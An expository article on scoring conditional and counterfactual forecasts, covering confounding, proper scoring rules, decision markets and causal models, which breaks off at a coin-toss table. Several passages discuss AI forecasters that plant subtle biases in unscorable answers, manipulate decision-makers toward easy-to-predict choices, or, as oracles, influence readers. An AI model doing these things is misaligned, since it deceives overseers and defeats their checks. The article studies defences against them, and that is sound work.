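# Checking conditional and counterfactual predictions when no ground truth will arrive

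## Why some predictions can never be checked against an outcome

A conditional prediction is a claim about what will happen if some condition comes about, such as how unemployment will change if the central bank raises interest rates. A counterfactual prediction is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Economists, doctors and intelligence analysts make both kinds, often as probabilities, and so do AI language models when people ask them to. Anyone can check an ordinary forecast once the actual outcome, which forecasters call the ground truth, is known. If a prediction depends on a condition that never came about, there is no outcome to check it against.

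*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical adviser to the United States government who must decide whether to recommend a face mask requirement during the COVID-19 pandemic. The adviser asks a panel of forecasters how many Americans will die of COVID-19 if the government mandates masks for at least three months, and how many will die if it does not. The paper warns against treating the difference between the two answers as the effect of the mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when deaths are climbing, so the fact that a mandate passed is evidence that the pandemic went badly. A forecaster can therefore honestly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one and still be convinced that mandates save lives.

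Here X stands for "the government mandates masks" and Y for "deaths pass some stated number". A *conditional forecast*, P(Y|X), is a probability for Y given that X occurs in whatever way it normally would, so it reflects everything that X's occurrence would reveal about the world. An *interventional forecast*, P(Y|do(X)), is a probability for Y if someone imposed X from outside, regardless of how the pandemic was going. The adviser needs the interventional forecast. A *counterfactual* concerns one particular case. If the mandate went ahead and deaths passed the number, the counterfactual question is whether they would have passed it without the mandate. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes these three levels, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, under the labels seeing, doing and imagining.

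### Where the three questions come apart

Conditional and interventional forecasts differ when X and Y share a common cause, a problem statisticians call confounding. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives a toy example with seven equally likely states of the world, in which American voters elect either Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush and North Korea may or may not launch a nuclear attack. The election result has no effect on the attack in any state. The attack depends instead on whether the North Korean leader keeps power, which is correlated with who wins the election. Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, so P(attack|Clinton) is 1/3. Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack, so P(attack|Bush) is 1/4. But if someone intervened to install either candidate, the probability of an attack would be 2/7. A voter who relied on the conditional forecasts would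 choose Bush to avoid a danger that the vote cannot affect.

The same thing happens in hospital records. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reproduces the results of two treatments for kidney stones, each given to 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases, and a less invasive procedure through a small puncture succeeded in 83%. But doctors had mostly used the puncture for patients with small stones, who do better with either treatment. Surgery succeeded more often both among patients with small stones (93% against 87%) and among those with large stones (73% against 69%). Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones. If stone size is the only common cause of treatment and outcome, we can estimate how often each treatment would succeed if everybody received it by averaging its two success rates, weighted by how common each stone size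 is. This gives about 83% for surgery and 78% for the puncture, the reverse of the original rates. Bottou and colleagues point out that nobody can fully trust such a correction without being sure of having found every confounder. Whether the data and assumptions together determine a unique interventional answer is called the problem of identification.

Randomizing treatment removes confounding, but it does not show what would have happened to a given person under a different treatment. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) borrow an example in which a player is offered $10,000 for calling a coin toss correctly, calls heads and loses. Both calls had the same chance of winning, so the interventional difference between them is zero. But on this toss, calling tails would have won the player $10,000.

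After a coin toss, everyone can see what the other call would have earned, but nobody can see how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Suppose half the patients in a randomized trial recover on a drug and half recover on a placebo. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent the recovery of everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Enrolling more patients would not show which is true, because no patient can be both on and off the drug at the same time. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that counterfactual questions depend on how a unit's outcome under treatment relates to its outcome without treatment, and that observed data cannot reveal this relationship, even in randomized experiments.

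### How forecasts get their scores, and when they get none

The Brier score, a simple rule for yes-or-no forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), which proposed the score, added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its figures run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. Its worked example has ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions. On the modern scale, the forecasts score about 0.095 on average. A forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which scores 0.21.

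With the squared gap, a forecaster also expects the best score when she reports the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the chance of rain is 80%. Her expected score is 0.16 if she reports 80% and 0.20 if she reports either 100% or 60%, where lower is better. In general, reporting a different probability from the one she believes raises her expected score by the square of the difference. A scoring rule is a *proper scoring rule* if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting her real probability, and it is strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score is strictly proper.

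Calibration is a separate check that needs many forecasts. If forecasts are calibrated, about 60 of 100 events given a probability of 0.6 should happen. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration more broadly, counting forecasts as calibrated on a set of events if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occurred. Brier published an early calibration table for 85 rain forecasts, in which it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. Calibration is a weak test on its own. If it rains on three of ten days, an unskilled forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish the rainy days from the dry ones.

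Both checks need an outcome, so neither can be applied to a conditional forecast whose condition fails. Such a forecast answers a *void question*, a conditional question whose condition did not occur. The forecasting platform Metaculus annuls void questions, which means it awards no score for them. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives the example of two questions about whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. The community put the chance at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. If Bing falls short, Metaculus scores the 44% forecast and annuls the other. Conditional betting markets work similarly. *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) describes a contract that costs 12 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens, but refunds the 12 cents if the condition fails.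 In both systems, even a wild answer to a void question leaves the forecaster's record unchanged.

### Late answers, conditional answers and answers that never come

Some predictions can be checked in principle, but only after a long wait. The number of people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, for example, can't be known until the century is over. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes slow feedback as one reason forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about catastrophe, because the people who made the forecast and the people who need it may be dead before anyone can score it.

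Other predictions can be checked only if a condition occurs, as with the mask mandate. Checking an interventional forecast also requires someone to bring X about for reasons unconnected with Y, which governments rarely do. If a government imposes a mandate because hospitals are overflowing, the death toll that follows is a fair test of P(Y|X) but a poor test of P(Y|do(X)), because the mandate was a response to conditions that also affect deaths.

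And there are answers that no amount of waiting will produce. The *effect* of the mandate is the difference between a world with it and a world without it, and only one of the two worlds will exist. Statisticians know this as the fundamental problem of causal inference. Questions about blame are of this type as well. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, discuss a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. Take one of them, Juanita, aged 55. Before she starts on the drug, her doctor can forecast whether she will develop diabetes, and time will tell. She can also ask whether she should take it, which means comparing two forecasts, of which time will test one. Once she has taken it for three years and fallen ill, the court asks whether the drug was the reason. By then, as Dawid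 and Musio observe, there is no unknown event left. Everyone agrees that she took Lipitor and that she has diabetes, and the dispute is over how the two facts are connected. (The judgment went to Pfizer.)

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, distinguish two ways a conditional forecast can be correct. It is *observationally correct* if it gives the right probabilities under every condition that has some chance of occurring, and *counterfactually correct* if it gives the right probabilities under the conditions that have no chance of occurring. "Counterfactually" here refers to options that will not be taken, not to single past cases like Juanita's.

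A set of forecasts can be observationally correct but badly wrong about outcomes that are never observed, and Boeken and colleagues show how a forecaster could even benefit from this. Suppose traffic is hard to predict on Route A and easy to predict on Route B. A forecaster who announces a terrible jam on Route A sends all the drivers to Route B, scores well there, and is never penalized for the false alarm because nobody drove on Route A. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a government adviser an exaggerated death toll under a mask mandate may prevent the mandate, and with it the only outcome that could have exposed the exaggeration.

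Checking whether forecasts are coherent requires no outcomes. A set of probabilities is *coherent* if a single probability distribution could produce them all. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a mandate, a 60% chance of passing the death threshold with a mandate, and a 40% chance without one. The overall chance of passing it must then be 50%. If the forecaster says 70%, the probabilities contradict one another, and a bettor could lock in a gain against the forecaster, known as the arbitrage profit. Incoherence is common. When Metaculus lists several outcomes of which only one can happen, it takes the community forecast for each separately, and nothing makes the forecasts add up to 100%.

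Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Someone who is certain that COVID-19 will kill every American by Friday, and who gives probability zero to everything that conflicts with this, is coherent. Coherence also constrains forecasts least where outcomes are missing. P(Y|X) is related to the forecaster's other answers by the rule P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X). If X has probability zero, both sides are zero whatever number the forecaster gives for P(Y|X).

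### Who relies on such answers

Governments rely on conditional predictions when they choose between policies, as do patients when they decide on a treatment. Intelligence agencies are particularly interested in counterfactuals about the past. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called FOCUS to help analysts work out how history would have differed if some actor had done something else on a given date. Every "lesson learned" from a failure rests on a counterfactual judgment that the agency would have avoided the failure had it worked differently. IARPA noted that best practices based on experience tend to be ineffective, and that no one had systematically studied how to do better.

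*CivWorldBench* (2026) notes that language models are increasingly used for forecasting, but that real-world forecasting tests offer few controlled experiments against which to check their predictions about interventions. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) put 40 questions about the results of five policies to language models and to twelve people familiar with Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system on a Chinese social network. The questions asked whether activity rose, fell or stayed stable because of the policy. To write the answer key, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the period before each policy, used it to estimate what activity would have been without the policy, and compared that estimate with the activity they observed. They counted a difference within 20% as stable, a cut-off they chose after seeing how the labels would divide. Each "correct" answer therefore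 depends partly on an estimate of something that never happened, and a forecaster who judged the real effect correctly could still be marked wrong if the statistical model had the baseline wrong.

Besides honest errors, forecasts can contain a *subtle distortion*, a small systematic error, planted or learned, in answers that are otherwise accurate and well reasoned. An AI forecaster might handle thousands of questions well but shade its answers five percentage points against one kind of policy, because someone trained it to or because it learned to from its data. An error of this size is hard to detect even with ordinary scoring. It adds an average Brier penalty of 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, per question, which is small compared with the random variation in individual outcomes. If the forecast is scored only when the policy is adopted, and adoption has a one in fifty chance, the expected penalty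 falls to 0.00005. If the policy will not be adopted at all, there is no penalty.

Anyone who wants to check such answers needs substitutes for the missing outcome. Mathematical proofs can show which scoring rules give a forecaster reason to be honest about conditions that may not occur. Statisticians can test a causal model against the data that do exist. Anyone can ask a question several ways and check whether the related answers are coherent. In simulated worlds, a researcher can change one thing and run events again. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) does this with changes such as switching a government to a republic. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) takes a similar approach to time series, because real data seldom contain the outcome under settings that a researcher chose. Real conditional forecasts and markets provide a record for the conditions that did occur. The last resort is other people's judgment,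 which Karger and colleagues used for their pandemic policies by asking panels of proven forecasters to predict one another's answers.

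## Scoring rules for predictions that apply only if a condition occurs

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed treating an "if" statement as a bet that may be called off. Someone who bets on "if X, then Y" wins if X and Y both happen, loses if X happens without Y, and gets the stake back if X does not happen (Baratgin, 2021, *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*). De Finetti called the statement itself true, false or void in the same three cases. The philosopher W. V. Quine took a similar view of ordinary speech (Égré, Rossi and Sprenger, 2022, *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*). A person who says "if it rains, they will cancel the match" has committed herself to something only if it rains. If it stays dry, Quine wrote, her affirmation is "as if it had never been made".

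Suppose a ticket costs q dollars, pays $1 if X and Y both happen, and is refunded if X does not happen. The buyer gains 1 − q dollars with probability P(X and Y) and loses q dollars with probability P(X and not Y). The price is fair when the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens when q is P(X and Y) divided by P(X), or P(Y|X). If X has a 20% chance and X and Y together have a 6% chance, the fair price is 30 cents. It would still be 30 cents if the chances were 2% and 0.6%, because with the refund, the probability of X does not by itself affect the fair price.

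### Why a conditional is not scored as an ordinary statement

Scoring "if X, then Y" like any other forecast, even when X fails, would require a statement that is true or false in every case and has the right probability. Most people who think Mary is 90% likely to go for a walk, given sunshine, would also put 90% on "if the sun shines, Mary will go for a walk". Adams's Thesis, named after the philosopher Ernest Adams, is the general claim that the probability of "if X, then Y" is P(Y|X). In 1976 David Lewis proved that no ordinary true-or-false statement can satisfy it, except in trivial cases.

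The proof is short, and *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (2019) gives its main steps. Suppose there is such a statement, K, which is true or false in every possible situation and whose probability is always P(Y|X), whatever else a person comes to believe. We can split its probability according to whether Y happens:

P(K) = P(K|Y) × P(Y) + P(K|not Y) × P(not Y).

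Suppose the person learns that Y is true. She is then certain of Y whether or not X holds, so her new probability for Y given X is 1, and K must have probability 1 too. If she learns that Y is false, K must have probability 0. Putting these values into the equation gives P(K) = P(Y). But K was supposed to have probability P(Y|X), so P(Y|X) = P(Y). Sunshine would then make no difference to the probability that Mary walks, and the same would hold for any other condition and outcome.

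Scoring a conditional prediction as true when its condition doesn't occur can reward forecasters for reporting the wrong probability. Logic textbooks often treat "if X, then Y" this way. Suppose a policy has a 2% chance of adoption and a 30% chance of working if adopted. Under the textbook rule, "if the government adopts the policy, it will work" is false only if the government adopts the policy and it fails, so the statement has a probability of 98.6%. A proper scoring rule would reward a forecaster for saying 98.6%, which is useless to anyone deciding whether to adopt the policy.

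The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed instead that the statement is true if Y holds in the possible world most like ours in which X is true. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* tests this on four equally likely worlds, one for each combination of X and Y. P(Y|X) is 0.5, but the Stalnaker conditional has probability 0.75 if the worlds without X most resemble the world with both X and Y, and 0.25 if they most resemble the world with X but not Y.

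De Finetti's third value avoids the problem. Among the cases in which the statement is true or false, the share in which it is true is P(X and Y) divided by P(X), as Adams's Thesis requires. Lewis's argument no longer works because it averages over all the cases in which Y happens or doesn't, including void ones.

Calling the bet off if X does not occur leaves the forecaster with a reason to report P(Y|X), while the known ways of forcing a verdict give her a reason to report something else. That is enough for scoring, but it doesn't prove that there is no fact about what would have happened. Adams (1965), in *Logic of Conditionals*, thought that "true" has no clear ordinary sense for conditionals whose condition proves false. Égré and colleagues point out an awkward asymmetry in that view, since people readily call a conditional true once they have seen X and Y, and false once they have seen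 X without Y.

### What a forecaster gains from honesty

Suppose exactly one of several conditions will occur. For each condition x, a forecaster believes that Y has probability p(x) and reports f(x). If x occurs, her expected Brier score is

(f(x) − p(x))² + p(x)(1 − p(x)).

The squared gap is the usual penalty for misreporting, and the other term is the loss she expects even if she is honest, because the outcome is uncertain. To get her overall expected loss, we multiply the sum for each condition by P(x), the chance that the condition occurs, and add the results. If her reports do not influence which condition occurs, they affect only the squared gaps, and honest reports make every gap zero. So scoring only the condition that occurs is proper.

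If P(x) is zero, however, the term for x is zero whatever she reports, so forecasts of 1% and 99% have the same expected score. Boeken and colleagues prove this for proper scoring rules in general. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score only if her forecasts are correct for every condition that can occur, but her forecasts for impossible conditions don't affect that score. The expected penalty for a poor forecast also shrinks in proportion to P(x), so a forecaster who could improve an answer with a day's research has little reason to do it for a condition with a one in a thousand chance.

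Here too, an honest forecaster reports the conditional forecast, P(Y|X), with all its confounding, as in the mask mandate example. The score gives the forecaster no incentive to report P(Y|do(X)) instead.

The same gap appears when developers train an AI model on conditional questions. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on resolved questions, but void questions produce no measurable error and so no adjustment. Two models that agree on every resolved question have the same training loss, even if they disagree on every void one. A model's answers to void questions therefore depend on how far what it learned from resolved questions generalises.

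Accuracy learned from conditions that occur should often carry over to conditions that don't. If nobody can tell in advance which conditions will fail, a model that habitually exaggerates the harm done by tariffs will be penalized when some of the tariffs go ahead. But some proposals clearly have no chance of being adopted, and a model could learn to answer questions about those differently without any resolved question counting against it. Governments also tend to adopt policies they expect to succeed, so a model trained on the results may overestimate how well the rejected policies would have worked.

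### When the forecast decides which condition occurs

So far the forecaster has had no influence over which condition occurs. But people usually ask for conditional forecasts to help them make a decision. Suppose a manager can fund one of two projects. The forecaster believes project A has a 60% chance of success and project B a 10% chance. The manager will fund whichever project gets the higher forecast and then score that forecast.

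If the forecaster is honest, the manager funds A, and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If she reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the manager funds B, so nobody will ever test the 5%, as with the false alarm about Route A. Her expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Lying cuts her loss by more than half but lowers the manager's chance of success from 60% to 10%.

She gains because B is easier to predict. An honest forecaster's expected Brier loss is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and falls towards zero as the outcome becomes more certain, so a near-certain failure gives her as good an expected score as a near-certain success.

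Changing to another scoring rule of the usual kind does not help. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker consults a single forecaster and always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the forecaster does best by being honest about that action. Hudson (2024) restates the result in *Joint Scoring Rules*. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes, for example swapping "success" and "failure", does not change the scores. With two outcomes, an honest forecaster's expected score under any strictly proper rule is a curve that bends upwards as p moves from 0 to 1. If the rule is also symmetric, the curve has the same height at 10% as at 90%, and its lowest point is at 50%. The forecaster therefore expects a better score at 10% than at 60%, and would rather see project B funded.

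Boeken and colleagues prove that the problem can be worse if we know nothing about how forecasts influence the choice. For example, a manager might fund B only if the forecaster gives it exactly 20%, and otherwise fund A. Here even the forecast that gets tested is false, and the forecaster is penalized for the error. But the expected loss from saying 20% is only 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, compared with 0.24 for an honest forecaster, who gets A.

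Betting markets give forecasters another motive to interfere. In a common design, each trader is paid according to how much she improves on the previous forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who is choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. If she is honest, the manager hires B, and she earns nothing because she did not change B's forecast. If she lowers B's forecast below 70%, the manager hires A, and she profits from having corrected A's forecast. She therefore has a reason to get A hired even though she believes B is more likely to finish on time.

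Ordinary training on past questions does not reward a model for influencing decisions, because the decisions have already been made. Hudson lists several ways the behaviour could arise anyway. A model might search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep the models with the best records, which would favour models that steer people towards predictable choices. Or a model trained only on history might generalise badly once its answers begin to affect what happens. These are hypotheses, and Hudson deliberately built the incentive to influence decisions into the experiments described below.

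### Deciding by lottery

Chen and colleagues restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest by having the decision-maker choose at random, a method called random resolution with inverse-probability weights. After the forecasts are in, the decision-maker draws an action from a lottery that gives every action a nonzero chance, then divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the action drawn. If an action has a 10% chance, its score is multiplied by ten when it is drawn, so it contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 times its ordinary expected score. The same is true of every other action, so the forecaster's expected score is the same as if she made a separate forecast about each action and would see all the results.

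Suppose the manager gives the project with the higher forecast a 90% chance and the other project a 10% chance.

| How the manager chooses and scores | Expected loss if honest (60% for A, 10% for B) | Expected loss if A is shaded (5% for A, 10% for B) |
|---|---|---|
| Always funds the higher forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Lottery, ordinary scores | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| Lottery, scores divided by the chance | 0.33 | 0.6325 |

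With the weights, the honest forecaster expects to lose 0.24 on A and 0.09 on B, or 0.33 in total. The dishonest forecaster also expects to lose 0.09 on B, but her false report raises her expected loss on A to 0.55² + 0.24 = 0.5425, for a total of 0.6325. The middle row shows that with a lottery but no weights, the dishonest forecaster still has the lower expected loss, because her lie makes A unlikely to be drawn and so unlikely to be tested.

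The lottery also removes confounding, as randomizing treatment does in a medical trial, so the conditional forecast and the interventional forecast are the same. This works only for conditions that somebody can bring about, such as a manager's choice between projects. Metaculus cannot use a lottery to decide whether Bing reaches a 5% market share.

A scoring rule can make honest reporting strictly best only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues prove this by imagining two experts who disagree only about an action that will never be taken. That action contributes nothing to the score, so both experts expect the same score from any given report. No scoring rule can therefore make each of them strictly prefer to report her own belief.

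Keeping the chances small makes the scores erratic. If an action has chance d of being drawn and L is the ordinary loss on it, the weighted loss is L/d with probability d and zero otherwise. Its variance is the average of L² divided by d, minus the square of the average of L, so it grows roughly as 1/d. An honest forecast of 10% for project B has an expected loss of 0.09. If the manager draws B one time in ten, the standard deviation of its weighted loss is about 0.8. If the manager draws B one time in a hundred, the standard deviation is about 2.6, and a single success for B would give the honest forecaster a weighted loss of 81 points.

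If the scores are payments, the decision-maker's budget determines the smallest chance she can give an action. Chen and colleagues show that her worst-case loss has no upper limit as the chance of an action approaches zero. If the largest payment for an action would be $1,000 before weighting and she can spend $50,000, she must give that action at least a 2% chance. She can give all the remaining probability to the action she likes best.

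Getting decision-makers to follow through on a random choice may be the harder problem. The project manager must be ready to hire the slower developer if the lottery picks that developer, and Chen and colleagues concede that a manager could not credibly promise to do this. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probability that they would take each action. When the forecaster is a model in training, tiny probabilities also mean that huge amounts of training data are needed before the rare actions occur.

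Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turn the scheme into a market with tickets. If the decision-maker takes an action that had a 5% chance of being chosen, each winning ticket for that action pays $20 instead of $1. Tickets for the other actions become worthless, and traders get no refund, whereas de Finetti's arrangement returns the bettor's stake. The lack of a refund gives traders a reason to care about every action at once. They do not need to know the chances in advance, as long as they trust that none of them is zero. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, propose replacing the lottery by scoring forecasts against stand-ins for the outcome, an idea borrowed from methods that score people by their peers' answers.

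### Paying the forecaster for good results

A decision-maker who will not choose actions at random can give the forecaster a stake in the result. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) analyses a scheme in which an expert recommends one action and predicts how well it will go, and the decision-maker always follows the recommendation. The paper shows that the scoring rules that keep the expert honest amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

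In a simple case, a success is worth 1 and a failure 0. The expert recommends a project, states its expected value m, and receives m shares for a total price of m²/2. She believes project A has a 0.6 chance of success and project B a 0.1 chance. If she recommends A and reports 0.6, her expected profit is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.18. If she exaggerates and reports 0.9, she buys too many shares and her expected profit falls to 0.135. If she recommends B, her expected profit is at most 0.005, whatever she reports. So she does best by recommending the better project and valuing it honestly. Othman and Sandholm's result does not apply here because the rule does not treat success and failure symmetrically.

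Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decision-maker can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action's result. If a treatment adds three years of life on average, for example, the expert has no strict incentive to reveal whether it adds three years for everyone or thirty years for one patient in ten. Any extra reward for getting such details right would tempt the expert to recommend actions with predictable results. The expert also makes no forecasts about the actions she does not recommend. If there are several experts, the decision-maker must prevent them from betting against the project, or some would profit from its failure. The decision-maker must also be able to say what each outcome is worth to her, which Hudson considers a serious obstacle, particularly if the outcome could change her values or her ability to report them honestly.

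Boeken and colleagues show how to reward accuracy as well, if the decision-maker knows that the available actions differ in value by more than some minimum. Suppose the manager knows that the two projects' chances of success differ by more than 0.4. She can pay $1 for a success plus an accuracy bonus of up to 40 cents, which is too small to make up for recommending the worse project. An honest forecaster expects to earn about 90 cents, and one who steers the manager to project B expects about 46. This is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer, who wanted rules that work for any beliefs the expert might have, including near-ties. But a manager who has to ask which project is better will rarely know how big the gap is.

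### Removing the reward for easy questions

Boeken and colleagues' other proposal starts from the two parts of the Brier score, the unavoidable loss and the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability. The forecaster lied about project A to swap a question with an unavoidable loss of 0.24 for one with an unavoidable loss of 0.09. If the manager could subtract the unavoidable loss and score only the squared gap, the forecaster would gain nothing from the swap.

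The manager does not know the true probability, but she can estimate the gap if she has taken the same action several times. Suppose she funds ten projects like A and six succeed. Chance variation in the observed success rate makes its squared gap from the forecast slightly too large on average, so she subtracts 0.6 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.027. A forecast of 5% then gets a penalty of 0.3025 − 0.027, or about 0.28. A forecast of 60% gets −0.027, but the penalty for a correct forecast averages exactly zero over many such groups. The formula needs at least two results for each action, so it cannot be used for a one-time decision.

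It also does little to encourage honest forecasts about actions that are not taken. The forecaster who says 5% for A and 10% for B still gets B funded, and her forecast for B is still correct, so her expected penalty is zero, the same as an honest forecaster's. She no longer gains by lying about project A, but she has a reason to tell the truth about it only if the manager might fund it.

### Setting forecasters against each other

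Hudson's remedy is to score two or more forecasters against one another. Each receives her own score minus the average score of her rivals, so the adjusted scores add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the manager towards an easy question, the question is just as easy for her rivals, so she gains nothing.

In the main version of the scheme, the manager resolves conflicting forecasts by believing the most favourable one for each project, and then picks the project that looks best. Suppose both forecasters say 5% for A and 10% for B. She funds B, and both score zero. This joint lie is unstable because either forecaster could switch to the honest 60% for A. The manager would then fund A, and the honest forecaster would expect to beat her rival by 0.55², or about 0.30. Overrating B also fails. If one forecaster says 90% for B, the manager funds it, and a rival who said 10% expects to win by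 0.64. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no forecaster can gain by changing her own reports, the manager takes the best action and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that no symmetric scoring rule without this zero-sum form can achieve this, and concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

Hudson describes honesty about actions not taken as only weakly incentivised, which means that a forecaster cannot do better by lying but may do just as well. A rival could exploit a sufficiently inaccurate forecast by getting the manager to take that action, but this risk deters very little in the example of the two projects. To get B funded, a rival would have to claim more than 60% for it, which is further from the truth than any forecast between 0 and 60%. Under the Brier score, both forecasters can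 therefore report anything in that range for B without risking a penalty. A logarithmic score, which penalises near-zero forecasts far more heavily, would rule out only reports below about 1 in 6,000.

Hudson considers a stricter version in which the manager always takes an action the forecasters disagree about, if there is one. This makes honesty about every action strictly best, but only if all the forecasters know the true probabilities exactly. With a little noise in their answers, they disagree about everything, and the manager chooses without regard to what she wants. A more practical version combines competition with a lottery limited to actions the manager would be willing to take if she knew the truth. The forecasters then do strictly best by being honest about all of those actions. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' scheme, the manager never has to risk a catastrophic action, but she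 has no guarantee of honest forecasts about the actions she has excluded.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured the actions that looked best according to the trained model's forecasts. Hudson set up the training so that a model could improve its score by influencing the choice. Without any remedy, models became very accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, while their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results levelled off early. Models trained to compete kept improving, as did the decision-maker's results. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. It worked fastest when the two competing forecasts came from the same model, with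 different parts randomly switched off to make the forecasts differ.

The theorems assume that all the forecasters have the same information. The simulation suggests that some disagreement does no harm, but it models a toy world, and Hudson leaves more realistic tests and a weaker assumption to future work. Like most work in this area, the theorems also assume that forecasters care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who care which decision is made, such as a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall that the mayor will hire if rain seems likely. The mayor can offset that interest with a suitable payment, but only if she knows how strong it is.

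### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes scoring an answer only when nobody has read it, so that the answer cannot influence the outcome. An "oracle" here is a powerful AI system that can only answer questions, and that might use its answers to manipulate people. In the proposed design, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the hidden answer with a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and is shut down before anyone reads the answer. The reward is I × S, where S is the score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The oracle gets no reward for an answer that people read, so it has no reason to make that answer persuasive.

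The oracle's best answer is its expectation of what will happen if nobody reads the answer. This is a conditional forecast, and it can be wrong when people do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to published forecasts. When a prediction was erased unread, the company made its basic profit. Otherwise it made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the network's prediction. For a company with a basic profit of 6, the network learned to predict 6, which was right when the prediction was hidden, but the company made 7.8 when it was public. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions and stayed well above zero on the public ones. A public forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

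The network also learned only from erasures, so learning is slow when erasures are rare. Hiding an answer also does not produce an outcome when the condition fails. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking an oracle whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to give a useful answer only if someone tries the treatment whenever an erasure happens.

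## What observed data can and cannot settle about a causal model

A forecast cannot be scored if its condition never occurs. But a forecaster usually has reasons for such a forecast, and if those reasons amount to a causal model, the model also has implications for things that did happen, which anyone can check against data. How much this check establishes depends on the kind of question the forecaster uses the model to answer.

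### Models made of equations

A *structural causal model* has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its causes. Some of the causes are unmeasured background factors, and the model includes probabilities for those. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example about a drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. They always survive if they take the drug, and 70% of them survive without it. Patients without resistance always die if they take the drug, but 30% of them survive without it. Doctors cannot see resistance, but they usually give the drug to patients with high blood pressure, which most resistant patients have and no other patients do.

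The equations let us answer all three of Pearl's kinds of question. At the level of *association*, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. At the level of *intervention*, we replace the equation for the doctors' choice with "everyone takes the drug", leave the other equations alone and recalculate. Then 25% survive, against 40% if nobody takes it. The drug does harm on average, but it looks good in the records because most of the patients who took it were resistant.

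At the *counterfactual* level, we might ask how likely it is that an untreated patient who died would have lived if she had taken the drug. We keep only the background conditions under which an untreated patient dies, then switch her to the drug and recalculate. The probability is about 2%, because only about 2% of the untreated patients who died were resistant.

Researchers rarely know the equations. They have data that the equations produced, and they have to work backwards.

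### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, X and U, and only X is visible. In model A, Y copies U. In model B, Y is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match (X xor U).

| U | X | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

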